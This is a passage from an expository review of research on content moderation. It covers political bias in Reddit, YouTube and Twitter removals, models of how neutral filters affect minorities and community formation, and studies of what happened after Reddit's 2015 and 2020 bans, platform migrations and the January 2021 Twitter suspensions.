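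Toxicity scores can't have caused the decline on Usenet, because the Usenet records end in 2005, long before Perspective API existed. Di Marco and colleagues attribute the general trend to social forces that have simplified languages before, such as contact between many people who need to understand one another.

On other measures, language has moved the opposite way. *The Digital Flynn Effect* (2017) found that the average length of words in posts on one social network increased over the years, by more than the ageing of its users could explain. *The rising entropy of English in the attention economy* reports that word entropy, a measure of variety, rose in American English during the twentieth century and was highest in the shortest kinds of media. Researchers therefore need to know how the same measure was changing in a similar community without the filter, because they can't subtract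 one standard trend from every result.

Suppose a forum introduces a filter, and the average number of distinct words per comment falls from 20 to 17 over the next two years. In a similar forum without a filter, it falls from 20 to 18. If the two forums would otherwise have changed alike, the filter accounts for one word of the three-word drop. If the average in the second forum had instead fallen to 16, that would suggest the filter had kept more distinct words per comment in the first forum than there would otherwise have been.

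Even a good comparison of forums can be misleading if the people posting change during the study. Suppose half of a forum's comments come from people who use 30 distinct words in each and half from people who use 10, for an average of 20. If the authors of half the wordier comments leave, the average falls to about 17, although nobody has changed how they write. Following the same users over time would avoid this mistake but miss the effect of users leaving. A proper study would have to measure both this effect and changes in how individuals write, and compare equal amounts of text.

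None of the studies of real removals measured the effect on vocabulary, so any conclusion is tentative. Researchers who tracked wording after a restriction on Instagram found new word forms, and no study covered here shows a filter shrinking the vocabulary of people who kept posting. Filters seem more likely to narrow a discussion by ending it early or driving some participants away. The effect on the balance of opinion then depends on whether the people who leave come mainly from one side.

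## Do moderators remove opposing views, and can neutral rules silence a minority?

One side of a political argument may lose more posts because moderators dislike its opinions or because its supporters break the rules more often. Researchers found evidence that Reddit moderators favour their own side, while on Twitter and YouTube unequal rule-breaking could explain much of the gap. A minority may also write less under rules that treat both sides alike, but the argument for this comes from a mathematical model.

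### Do moderators favour their own side?

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, compared the politics of Reddit's volunteer moderators with the politics of the comments they removed, which came from 1.2 million users. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, reports that the researchers examined more than 600 million comments. The data covered over a hundred local subreddits, according to Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. Local forums are a good choice because their members share a place rather than a party, whereas moderators of a forum for one party's supporters can say that opponents' comments are off topic.

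Huang and colleagues estimated people's political leanings from their language and networks. Çıtak reports an average of 58 for users and 62 for moderators on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). This gap doesn't show bias in removals, because moderators could be well to the left of their members and still treat everyone alike. Moderators whose politics match their members' exactly could also delete opponents' comments.

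The main finding is that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their own leaning. The abstract does not include the size of the difference, and with so much data even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Suppose moderators removed 2.00% of 100 million comments from their own side and 2.05% of 100 million from the other. The 50,000 extra removals would be highly statistically significant, but no reader would notice the difference.

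One side being ruder probably can't explain the whole pattern. If conservatives were ruder, moderators of either leaning would remove more conservative comments, but Huang told Godfrey that biased moderation was not limited to one side. People may still be ruder when they are outnumbered, or members may report opponents' comments more often, bringing more of them to moderators' attention. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to compare comments that were equally rude and that users had reported equally often.

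Moderators could easily favour their own side if they wanted to. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes Reddit's volunteer moderators as having almost unlimited power over what people may say in their forums.

In at least one other community, however, the bias was small. *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) tested users' complaints about biased moderators in a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters. Moderators were more likely to act against comments with unpopular views, but the effect was negligible compared with the total amount of moderation, according to a later summary in *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019).

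Moderators also face accusations of deleting criticism of themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) examined 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits. In the average community, moderators removed 102 items that did not mention them for every one that did. Removing items that mention moderators is therefore a small part of moderation, but critics' posts may still be removed at a higher rate than others. If only one item in a thousand mentions the moderators, for example, one removal in 103 would mean that they remove those items about ten times as often as others.

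### What happens after a biased removal?

Huang and colleagues also studied what people wrote after moderators removed one of their comments. They used matching to compare these users with similar users who had not had a comment removed. They found that removals had a chilling effect, with users writing less about politics in the same subreddit afterwards. Counting removed comments may therefore understate the loss of opposing views.

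Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure. Two users may have similar records, but one may have had a comment removed during a bitter argument that would have put them off politics anyway. Users whose comments were removed may also have kept writing about politics in another subreddit, so the result shows only that they posted fewer political comments in that forum.

Finally, the researchers ran a counterfactual simulation, which compares what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. It indicated that politically biased removal makes echo chambers more intense. The direction of this effect is unsurprising, because deleting mainly opposing comments leaves a more like-minded collection. Its size would be more informative, but a simulation can't fully predict how people would have behaved under unbiased moderators. Some would have replied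 to the comments that stayed up, and others might have left because of them.

The removals and later comments in this study are recorded behaviour, but the political leanings are estimates. The chilling effect depends on how good the matches are, and the increase in echo chamber intensity comes from a model. Huang told Godfrey that echo chambers distort people's sense of what is normal and can radicalise some of them, but the study measured comments rather than attitudes.

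Huang's proposed remedies include clearer rules, published statistics on removals, checks on moderators' political bias and telling users when their comments are removed. Notification would make abuse easier to spot, but it might also strengthen the chilling effect. On Facebook, people wrote less after the platform deleted one of their comments and warned them, whereas hiding comments without telling the users who wrote them had no significant effect.

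### Two tests for bias

Politicians often cite unequal removal rates as proof that platforms censor one side. In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) explain why whether unequal rates show bias depends on how one defines it, and they borrow two definitions from research on algorithmic fairness.

Independence requires the removal rate to be the same for both sides:

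P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

Separation requires equal rates only among comments that are alike in every respect that could justify removal, such as containing hate speech. If J stands for these characteristics, then for every value of J:

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

The following invented example has 1,000 comments from each side. Moderators remove 1% of civil comments by mistake and half of abusive ones, whichever side wrote them.

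| | Left: written | Left: removed | Right: written | Right: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 900 | 9 (1%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Abusive | 100 | 50 (50%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 59 (5.9%) | 1,000 | 157 (15.7%) |

These moderators satisfy separation, but they fail independence because the right loses comments at more than twice the rate of the left. To satisfy independence, they could cut the right's losses to 59 comments by removing only 52 of its 300 abusive comments (about 17%) while still removing half of the left's, but most people would call that biased.

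Jiang and colleagues applied both tests to 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They collected the comments in January 2018 and counted those missing in June as removed. They classified each video as left or right according to whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share links to its publisher's website.

About 4.20% of comments under right-leaning videos disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones, so YouTube failed the test of independence. But the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, and the videos had more dislikes and were more likely to contain false claims. To account for such differences, Jiang and colleagues estimated the probability that a comment with given characteristics would be under a right-leaning video, called its propensity score, and compared comments with similar scores. The removal rates were then 2.52%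 for right-leaning videos and 2.51% for left-leaning ones, so there was no evidence against separation.

However, comments under videos from politically extreme channels disappeared about 50% more often than those under videos from centrist channels. Since the data included more extreme channels on the right than on the left, this difference may partly explain why conservatives felt YouTube was treating them unfairly.

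The separation test is only as convincing as its list of justifications for moderation. Jiang and colleagues included a video's dislikes in that list because unpopular videos may attract more users who report comments. But if left-wing users organised to dislike and report right-wing videos, adjusting for dislikes would hide the effect of their campaign. When the researchers excluded videos with nearly neutral scores, some cut-offs suggested bias against the right and others bias against the left. These mixed results support neither accusation, but they make the near-perfect equality look partly accidental.

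For the question of echo chambers, a bigger limitation is that the researchers classified the videos, not the comments. YouTube lets channel owners delete comments under their own videos, and the data don't show who removed what. If every owner deleted comments from political opponents, removal rates could be the same under left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The researchers would then find no bias, even though every comment section had become an echo chamber. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, who compared each comment's leaning with that of the moderators.

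### Unequal rule-breaking

Suspensions on Twitter were even more unequal. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active accounts from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

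The users with Trump hashtags had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The difference remained, even when only Republicans rated the sites. The Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots, which is another reason for a platform to suspend them. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, quotes the paper's conclusion that political orientation was not a unique predictor of suspension.

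Conservatives also shared more low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar gap on X's Community Notes, where a post counts as misleading only if users with diverse views agree that it is. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform.

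This evidence shows that a neutral policy could have produced unequal suspensions, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral. Mosleh and colleagues don't rule out bias, and they didn't know why Twitter suspended each account. The nine months they studied included the attack on the US Capitol, and some suspensions after it may have had little to do with links to news sites. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* finds little empirical evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives. These studies concern platforms' own enforcement, so they can't show whether volunteer moderators are fair.

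Moderators can change the balance of a discussion even when they remove comments fairly. In the invented example above, the right wrote half of the comments but only 47% of those left after moderation. Its share of the civil comments, however, was 44% both before and after. Rules against abuse, applied without bias, can change the balance of civil opinion only by changing what civil people write.

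### How a neutral rule could discourage a minority

Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, describe one way neutral rules could silence a minority. The title comes from a theory published in 1974 by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. She argued that people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their opinion seem even rarer and so silences more of them. In Bao and Liu's model, a filter can start a similar process by giving civil posts a larger audience.

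The model has a majority and a minority, each with some users who write toxic posts and others who write civil ones. A filter removes a share of the toxic posts without regard to politics. The argument then goes as follows:

1. With fewer posts competing for attention, each remaining post reaches more readers.
2. Most of the people who read a minority user's post belong to the majority, and many of them dislike it because of the side it comes from.
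3. Minority users expect more hostility than approval, so a larger audience makes posting less attractive and some of them stop.
4. Majority users expect mostly approval, so a larger audience encourages them to post more.

The outcome depends on α, the weight that readers give to a post's politics rather than its tone, which runs from 0 (only tone matters) to 1 (only politics matters). If α is 0.5, a reader on the author's side has a 50% chance of reacting positively to a civil post and a 25% chance of reacting negatively. For an opponent, these chances are reversed.

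If a negative reaction hurts an author as much as a positive one pleases them, a reader from the author's own side is worth +0.25 on average, and an opponent −0.25. When the majority makes up 70% of users, a minority author can expect 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25 = −0.1 per reader, while a majority author can expect +0.1. The model multiplies these values by the post's reach, so anything that increases reach discourages the minority author and encourages the majority one. The minority does not disappear completely, because authors also have reasons to post that don't depend on reactions.

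Two conditions must hold for the groups to move in opposite directions. Readers must dislike the other side strongly, though not too strongly, and the groups must be unequal in size. More exactly, α must lie between these values:

lower limit = (2 + ω) / [(1 + 2δ)(1 − ω)]

upper limit = (2 + ω) / [(1 − 2δ)(1 − ω)]

Here δ is the majority's share of users minus one half, and ω is −1 if a negative reaction hurts as much as a positive one pleases, and closer to 0 if it hurts less. For a majority of 70% (δ = 0.2) and ω = −1, the limits are about 0.36 and 0.83. Below 0.36, filtering encourages civil users on both sides, because even opponents react well enough to make a larger audience attractive. Above 0.83, it discourages both sides. If the groups are equal in size, both limits are 0.5, so the two sides always respond to filtering in the same way.

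The effect also requires authors to care a good deal about hostility. With a 70% majority, the lower limit reaches 1 when ω is −0.25, so if a negative reaction hurts authors no more than a quarter as much as a positive one pleases them, even extreme partisan dislike won't make filtering discourage the minority. Bao and Liu cite a survey in which roughly 22% of content creators censored themselves to avoid negative reactions, so hostility seems to matter to some people.

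Their main results give the direction of the change but not its size. If a fifth of each group writes toxic posts and the filter catches all of them, solving the model for the example with α = 0.5 gives a fall in the share of civil minority users who post from 47.4% to 47.0%, while the majority's share rises from 52.6% to 53.0%. With α = 0.8, the minority's share falls from 41.7% to 40.4%. In the model, a neutral rule can therefore discourage a civil minority from posting, but the effect is small with these values.

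Bao and Liu also conclude that stricter filtering widens the gap in how much the two groups enjoy what they read. Both groups benefit from seeing less abuse, but majority readers also see a larger share of posts from their own side. However, this result depends on their assumption that the two groups have equal numbers of toxic users, which means that a larger share of the minority is toxic. If a fifth of all users are toxic and the majority makes up 70%, a third of the minority is toxic but only a seventh of the majority. With α = 0.5, removing every toxic post then cuts the minority's share of all posts from about 27% to 23%. If the same fraction of each group were toxic, the minority's share would hardly change.

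The model also leaves hostile replies in place. A filter that also removed them would make negative reactions hurt less, which Bao and Liu compare to moving ω closer to 0. They expect the mechanism to still work within the relevant range of ω, but a filter that removed enough hostile replies could eliminate it.

### Would personalisation protect the minority?

In an extension of the model, Bao and Liu let the platform show each post mainly to readers on the author's own side. This protects minority authors from hostile readers but shrinks their audience.

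When partisan dislike is strong, the protection outweighs the loss of readers, and civil minority users post more. In the example with α = 0.5, a minority author's expected reaction turns from negative to positive once the platform hides more than about 57% of the content that would have crossed between the groups. When partisan dislike is weak, opponents often react well to civil posts, so losing them as readers makes the minority post less.

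Personalisation may therefore preserve the range of views that people express while narrowing the range that they read, because the minority keeps writing but mostly for its own members. If the filter is too lenient, personalisation also increases the minority's toxic posts, because the people who write them also find a more sympathetic audience.

Neutral users, who care only about tone, could help the minority without separating the groups. With α = 0.5 and a 70% majority among partisan users, filtering stops discouraging the minority once neutral users make up more than about 29% of the platform. But neutral users post less under stricter filtering unless they make up at least half of the platform, because partisans on both sides are unenthusiastic about their posts.

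### When moderation keeps a mixed community together

In Bao and Liu's main model, people stay on the platform however unpleasant it becomes. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, instead assume that people leave if they dislike too much of what others write, but don't worry about reactions to their own posts.

Each user in this model writes from one point on a line, such as a left-right political scale, and accepts posts from a range around that point. Without personalisation, a user who gains 1 from each acceptable post and loses b from each unacceptable one will stay if the acceptable share is at least b/(1 + b). For example, someone who loses 4 from each unacceptable post stays if at least 80% of posts are acceptable. The platform moderates by choosing a window on the line and banning everyone who writes from outside it.

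In a hypothetical forum, 50 left-leaning users, 50 right-leaning users and 20 trolls all post equally often. The left-leaning and right-leaning users accept each other's posts but not the trolls', while the trolls accept everything. The left-leaning users want at least 86% of posts to be acceptable, and the right-leaning users want at least 80%. At first, each of them finds 83% acceptable, so the left-leaning users start to leave. Each departure increases the trolls' share of the posts. Once more than 20 users have left, the acceptable share drops below 80% and the right-leaning users start to leave as well, until only the trolls remain.

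If the platform bans the 20 trolls at the start, all 100 others stay and keep reading one another. Banning some speech then widens the range of opinions on the platform. Dwork and colleagues prove that even a few trolls can keep a platform almost empty if they arrive first and nobody else tolerates them. The order matters because three trolls joining an established forum of 1,000 people would drive away only the least tolerant.

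Moderation can also narrow the range of views in this model. Dwork and colleagues describe a platform with equal numbers of far-left, centre-left, centre-right and far-right users. The far left accepts everyone, while each of the other groups accepts only itself and the group immediately to its left. If the platform admits everyone, each group attracts the next and they all join. If it bans the far left and the far right arrives first, nobody else joins. The ban removes a group that the centre-left liked reading, and the centre-left would have attracted the centre-right.

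Better personalisation does not always help either. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a sports league forum where fans who care about only one team would normally find too little to interest them. If the feed shows these fans more posts about their team, they join and write many more such posts, which may drive away people who want to discuss the whole league.

This model places all speech on a single line, so it can't distinguish a rude person with ordinary opinions from a polite person with unusual ones. Bao and Liu make that distinction but leave out the possibility that abuse drives people away. A filter could lead some minority users to stay and discourage others on the same platform from posting.

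### What data would distinguish the explanations?

Biased moderators and the two models predict different things when a forum starts removing more toxic posts:

| What to measure | Biased moderators | Bao and Liu | Dwork and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of equally rude comments | More from the side that moderators oppose | Equal for both sides | Equal for both sides if the window excludes only trolls |
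| Civil minority users who never lost a post | No clear prediction | They post less if the forum is lopsided and hostile | More of them join or stay |
| Hostile reactions to each civil minority post | No clear prediction | More, because more opponents read it | Not part of the model |

Huang and colleagues found less political speech among people whose comments had been removed, whereas Bao and Liu predict silence among people who have not been moderated. A study that followed only users with removed posts would miss this second group.

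The best test would introduce a stricter toxicity filter in some forums, chosen at random. Randomising forums would work better than randomising individual users, because both models depend on how people respond to changes in what everyone else writes. Researchers would estimate each user's political leaning beforehand, then record who posts, who leaves and how people react to each post. If Bao and Liu are right, civil minority users should post less in lopsided forums with strong partisan dislike, but in evenly divided forums the two sides should respond alike.

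Researchers would also need the text of removed posts and the number of readers from each side who saw each post. Platforms have much of this information but rarely share it. Researchers used to collect Reddit comments as people posted them and check later which had disappeared, but *Perceptions of Moderators* notes that Pushshift, the service it used for this, has since gone offline. The Reddit removals that Zhou and colleagues collected could help separate human moderators' decisions from bots', but they cover only people who had a post removed. Jiang and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve what they remove, since critics and researchers can't check accusations of bias without it.

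## What happens when communities are banned or rules are loosened?

When Reddit bans a forum, it usually lets the members keep their accounts. Because the date of the ban is known, researchers can compare what those people wrote elsewhere on Reddit before and after it. This makes a ban a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for only some people, although platforms don't choose at random which forums to close.

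Researchers also need a comparison group, because other events can affect users at the same time as a ban. In July 2015, a few weeks after Reddit banned several forums, moderators shut 2,278 subreddits in protest at the dismissal of a Reddit employee, and activity fell across the site. Researchers usually use a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change among comparable users from the change among affected users, as the study of delayed removals on r/ChangeMyView did. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without the ban. That is hard to guarantee because the forums Reddit bans may already be changing differently, as Cirulli and colleagues found with polarisation.

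People who leave also drop out of the data. If the most hostile members go, average toxicity falls even if nobody changes how they write, and average word use can fall for the same reason. Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, but it can't show what those who leave write on other sites.

### The 2015 bans

In June 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where people posted pictures of overweight people to ridicule them, and later that summer it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum that year. They matched each member with a user of other forums that members also visited. The two accounts were similar in age, number of posts and total votes from other users.

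To track hate speech, the researchers built a list of terms for each forum. A program called SAGE compared the forum's posts with a random sample from all of Reddit and picked the 100 most characteristic words. Subtracting one frequency from the other mostly picks out common words such as "and", while dividing one by the other picks out words that hardly anyone uses. SAGE is a compromise between these two methods.

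Two people then read ten random uses of each word and judged whether it usually expressed hatred, and a third person settled disagreements. This removed words such as "IQ" and "cellulite", which other Redditors often use innocently. It left 18 terms for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for the racist forum.

After the bans, members were more likely than matched users to stop posting or delete their accounts:

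| | Stopped posting | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 21% | 12% |
| Their matched users | 10% | 11% |
| Racist forum members | 19% | 21% |
| Their matched users | 16% | 13% |

The members who stayed posted about as much as the matched users, but they used far fewer hate terms. The gap in hate-term use between the two groups shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Measured with the unfiltered lists of 100 words, it shrank by 82% and 59%, respectively.

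Much of this drop may reflect the removal of posts in the banned forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the analysis included those posts. For example, if someone writes half their words in a forum that is later banned, where 1% are hate terms, and half elsewhere, where 0.1% are, their overall rate is 0.55%. If they write everything elsewhere after the ban, and still use hate terms there at the same rate, their overall rate falls by 82%, to 0.1%.

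Another result from 2015 avoids this problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 subreddits where former members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their activity after the ban, and 275 where former members of the racist forum did. Neither the newcomers nor the existing users in those subreddits began to use significantly more hate terms. So the members did not take the banned forums' language with them, but there is little sign that they became more polite in places they already visited. The ban seems to have worked mainly by removing the place where they wrote such things.

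Members tried to regroup in copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but these soon died out or were also banned by Reddit. Others moved to Voat, where 1,536 usernames exactly matched those of r/fatpeoplehate users. Chandrasekharan and colleagues conclude that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet as a whole less hateful.

### The ban of June 2020

On 29 June 2020, after the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Reddit prohibited hateful content and banned about 2,000 subreddits. The best known were r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum.

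*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 17,000 people who had commented every month in at least one of 15 large banned forums. It compared their comments in other forums during the seven months before and after the ban. About 15.6% stopped commenting altogether, and in 14 of the 15 forums the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Toxicity fell by 6.6% among those who stayed.

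That version had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added one, made up of about 17,000 users of three large forums on news, politics and general questions. Only about 2% of the comparison users left, and the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%. No reader would notice a change that small: the average toxicity score of the members who stayed went from 0.147 to 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1.

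The average change was small, but about 5% of those who stayed became much more toxic, with their scores rising by over 0.1 points. Cima and colleagues describe this as a rise of more than 70%, but that percentage compares the rise with the group's average score, not with each person's own. Someone who went from 0.3 to 0.4 would count, although their score rose by only a third. Scores also fluctuate more when people write few comments, but the pattern remained among people who had been consistently active.

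A minority therefore probably did become much more toxic after the ban, but they had little reach. Most of them did not comment much more than before, and other users did not give them more votes. It is also unclear how much of the rise the ban caused, because the seven months afterwards included a presidential election.

### Did members leave, and did they use fewer slurs?

Di Lizia and Shevchenko reached a more favourable verdict on the same ban. They used nearly all public Reddit comments from 2020 and identified 189,000 people who had commented in any of 112 banned forums between January and March. They left out comments in the banned forums, so closing these forums could not lower the results automatically. (They say that Cima and colleagues failed to do this, but the before-and-after comparison in both versions of that study uses only comments made elsewhere.)

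They found no more departures among members than among other users. This contradicts the 15.6% figure, possibly because the studies counted different users. Many of the 189,000 had visited only occasionally, whereas Cima and colleagues followed regulars and compared them with users of some of the most popular forums. Cima and colleagues also counted anyone who was active in the seven months before the ban and silent afterwards, which would include a regular who quit in May, before the ban.

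The core members, who had made the largest share of their comments in banned forums, wrote 5% to 10% more comments in the rest of Reddit after the ban. This increase came from left-wing members, who wrote about 15% more, while right-wing members commented about as much as before. The data from Cima and colleagues show a similar left-right difference. Comments elsewhere by regulars of r/ChapoTrapHouse fell to 80% of their earlier number and those by regulars of r/The_Donald to 56%, compared with 72% for the comparison group. Left-wing members probably found it easier to replace the forums they had lost.

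Di Lizia and Shevchenko measured hate speech by counting slurs from a published list. They avoided toxicity scores because ordinary swearing scores almost as high as hatred of a group. After the ban, former members used about 20% fewer slurs per comment. This is compatible with a 4% fall in toxicity, since slurs are rare and contribute little to the average score.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko tested whether members of the banned forums used fewer slurs only because they had moved to politer ones. They compared these members with other people commenting under the same post, and even in the same thread. Most of the reduction remained, so politer surroundings or stricter moderators can't fully explain it. Members of similar forums that Reddit hadn't banned showed no such fall.

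The cause is less certain. The researchers suggest that users had carried habits from the banned forums into other discussions, and that these habits faded over about ten weeks after the ban. If so, one would expect core members, who had the most exposure, to change the most, but the fall was about the same for occasional visitors. The ban may instead have served as a warning to anyone who knew one of the forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think this unlikely because Reddit punished forums rather than individuals, though users may not have made that distinction. Some members may also have switched to coded words that are not on the list.

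### What happened to the forums' own vocabulary?

In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021) looked for words that marked out each of the same 15 forums, such as "slapshot" would for a hockey forum. They did not try to decide which words were hateful. They discarded the 10,000 most common words on Reddit, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of word frequencies that Gerlach and colleagues examined, to find the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from 70 million comments across the site.

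For each user, they calculated:

change = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here b is the share of in-group words in the person's comments during the 60 days before the ban, and a is the share during the 60 days after it. Someone who goes from two such words per thousand to one has a score of (1 − 2)/(1 + 2), or about −0.33. A score of −1 means the person stopped using these words.

Users of nearly every forum used in-group words less often. The main exception was r/The_Donald, whose users had probably adjusted long before June because Reddit had stopped most of them from posting in February. Members of forums for dark jokes hardly changed, while users of openly white supremacist and fascist forums reacted most strongly. The 100 most active members of those forums typically cut their commenting by more than two thirds, and their use of in-group vocabulary fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale above.

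Across all 15 forums, the most active members reduced their commenting more than others did. This and the finding that core members wrote more can both be true. If someone wrote 60 comments in a forum and 40 elsewhere before the ban, then 50 elsewhere after it, their total fell by half while their commenting in the rest of Reddit rose by a quarter.

If people stop using these words, a measure of group differences in language would show less division. But people may use a forum's nicknames and running jokes only with its other members, so dropping them in a cookery forum doesn't mean that anyone has changed their mind about politics.

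### News sharing found a new home

*Echo Tunnels* (Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson, 2023) measured political division on Reddit by where people shared news. The researchers collected 8.5 million links to outlets that the ratings organisation AllSides had classified from left to right. They scored each subreddit's politics by which other subreddits its commenters used. A subreddit scores further right if it shares more commenters with r/Conservative than with r/progressive. r/The_Donald, for example, scored 4.37 standard deviations to the right of the average subreddit.

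Most news sharing was only mildly divided. Just 10.4% of links appeared in openly partisan forums, but the division there was extreme, which is why the researchers describe tunnels rather than one large echo chamber.

From 2016 to early 2020, links to far-right outlets appeared in forums with an average score of 2.34. When r/The_Donald emptied, right-wing news on Reddit fell by 30% in a month. But the average score had recovered by May 2020 and was 2.04 from then on. Links had apparently moved to r/Conservative, whose share of far-right news rose from 15% in February to 39% in May. Mok and colleagues conclude that partisan news sharing was resistant to Reddit's largest moderation event.

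The recovery in May came before the mass ban in June, so it shows how users reacted to the February restrictions on r/The_Donald, not to the ban. The study also had no comparison group, and 2020 was an election year. Far-right news fell from 14.0% of all news links before the restrictions to 10.4% after May, but how separately people shared it hardly changed.

A community can therefore become less abusive without becoming less divided. Cima and colleagues cite earlier work which found that after Reddit quarantined and then restricted r/The_Donald, activity and toxicity fell, but users shared more polarised and less accurate news. The reduction in hostility is disputed, because other researchers found that the quarantine made little difference to racist and misogynistic comments.

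### Moving to a separate website

A ban can also push a community off the platform. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities whose leaders organised a move. Members of r/The_Donald went to thedonald.win after Reddit restricted the forum in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, went to incels.co after Reddit banned it in November 2017.

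The researchers fitted a line to each community's daily figures for 120 days before and after the move:

daily figure = a + b·t + J·i + S·i·t

Here t is the number of days since the move, and i is 0 before it and 1 after. J is the jump at the move, and S is the change in the slope of the line.

For r/The_Donald, daily posts dropped by about 14,400, or 55% of the earlier average, and active users dropped by 65%. The daily number of posts then rose by about 121 more each day than it had before, which would have made up the loss in about 120 days. But this growth disappeared when the researchers left out the weeks after George Floyd's killing, so the news probably caused it. Posts in the incel community dropped by 73%. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers.

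The people who moved were the more committed users, which helps explain why posts per active user rose by 31% in the Trump community and more than doubled among the incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found identical usernames on the old and new sites, 8,651 for the Trump community and 286 for the incels. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, and most posted less after moving. The busiest 25% cut their posting by about three-quarters.

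The Trump community's tone became harsher. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that scored as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase on the earlier average. Members also wrote "we" and "they" more often. The incel community showed no clear change.

A ban can reduce the total amount of abuse even if the community becomes more toxic as it shrinks. If posts fall to 45% of their earlier number and the toxic share rises by 42%, the number of toxic posts falls to about 64% of what it was (0.45 × 1.42). The true figure immediately after the move was probably lower still, because members also mentioned their targets less. However, the remaining abuse can become concentrated among people who mostly agree with each other.

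It is harder to say whether this makes the members more extreme. If the angriest people are the most likely to move, the new site's users will be more hostile on average even if none of them has changed. Hostility is also a poor guide to how closed a community is, because members of a complete echo chamber could be friendly to one another. Cima and colleagues mention a study of political users who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a smaller right-wing platform, and were less toxic there, probably because they met fewer opponents to argue with.

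The material sometimes spreads beyond the smaller site. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) describes research on YouTube creators who kept their removed videos on BitChute, a site with laxer rules. Ordinary Twitter users then spread links to those videos.

### The Twitter suspensions of January 2021

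Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account and about 70,000 others on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. Because the ban targeted individuals, it removed them from their followers' feeds as well as stopping them from posting.

According to Buntain and Snegovaya, McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that people who had followed the suspended accounts tended to share less misinformation afterwards. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a similar pattern for posts about vaccines. Content from the community around right-wing US leaders, which had included Trump's own account, fell sharply compared with earlier trends but later partly recovered.

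Buntain and Snegovaya studied whether the people who remained became more polarised. They surveyed Twitter users around the November 2020 election and collected tweets from 1,778 of them for 2020 and 2021. They estimated each user's daily political position from the news sites the user linked to. They then looked for a jump and a change in slope in January 2021, as in the equation above, and did the same for Reddit users whose earlier behaviour was similar to the Twitter users'.

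The Twitter users' links immediately became more extreme, by about the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. The Reddit users showed neither change, and became less extreme right after the attack. This makes it less likely that the news alone caused the jump on Twitter, although Twitter users may have reacted differently to the same news.

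The later drift could partly reflect which users left. Only 1,335 of the accounts were still active in the final round of data collection, and conservatives were more likely to have left. If those conservatives had been linking to far-right sites, the remaining users would look more moderate without having changed.

The survey asked about political attitudes only once, before the suspensions, so "polarisation" in this study means a gap between the news sites that people link to. Someone may link to a partisan site more often during a crisis without feeling any colder towards the other party. The Reddit studies did not survey members' attitudes, so none of this research can establish whether filtering polarises attitudes.

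### When platforms loosen their rules

Two large platforms have since loosened their moderation. Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and soon restored many suspended accounts, including Trump's. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech.

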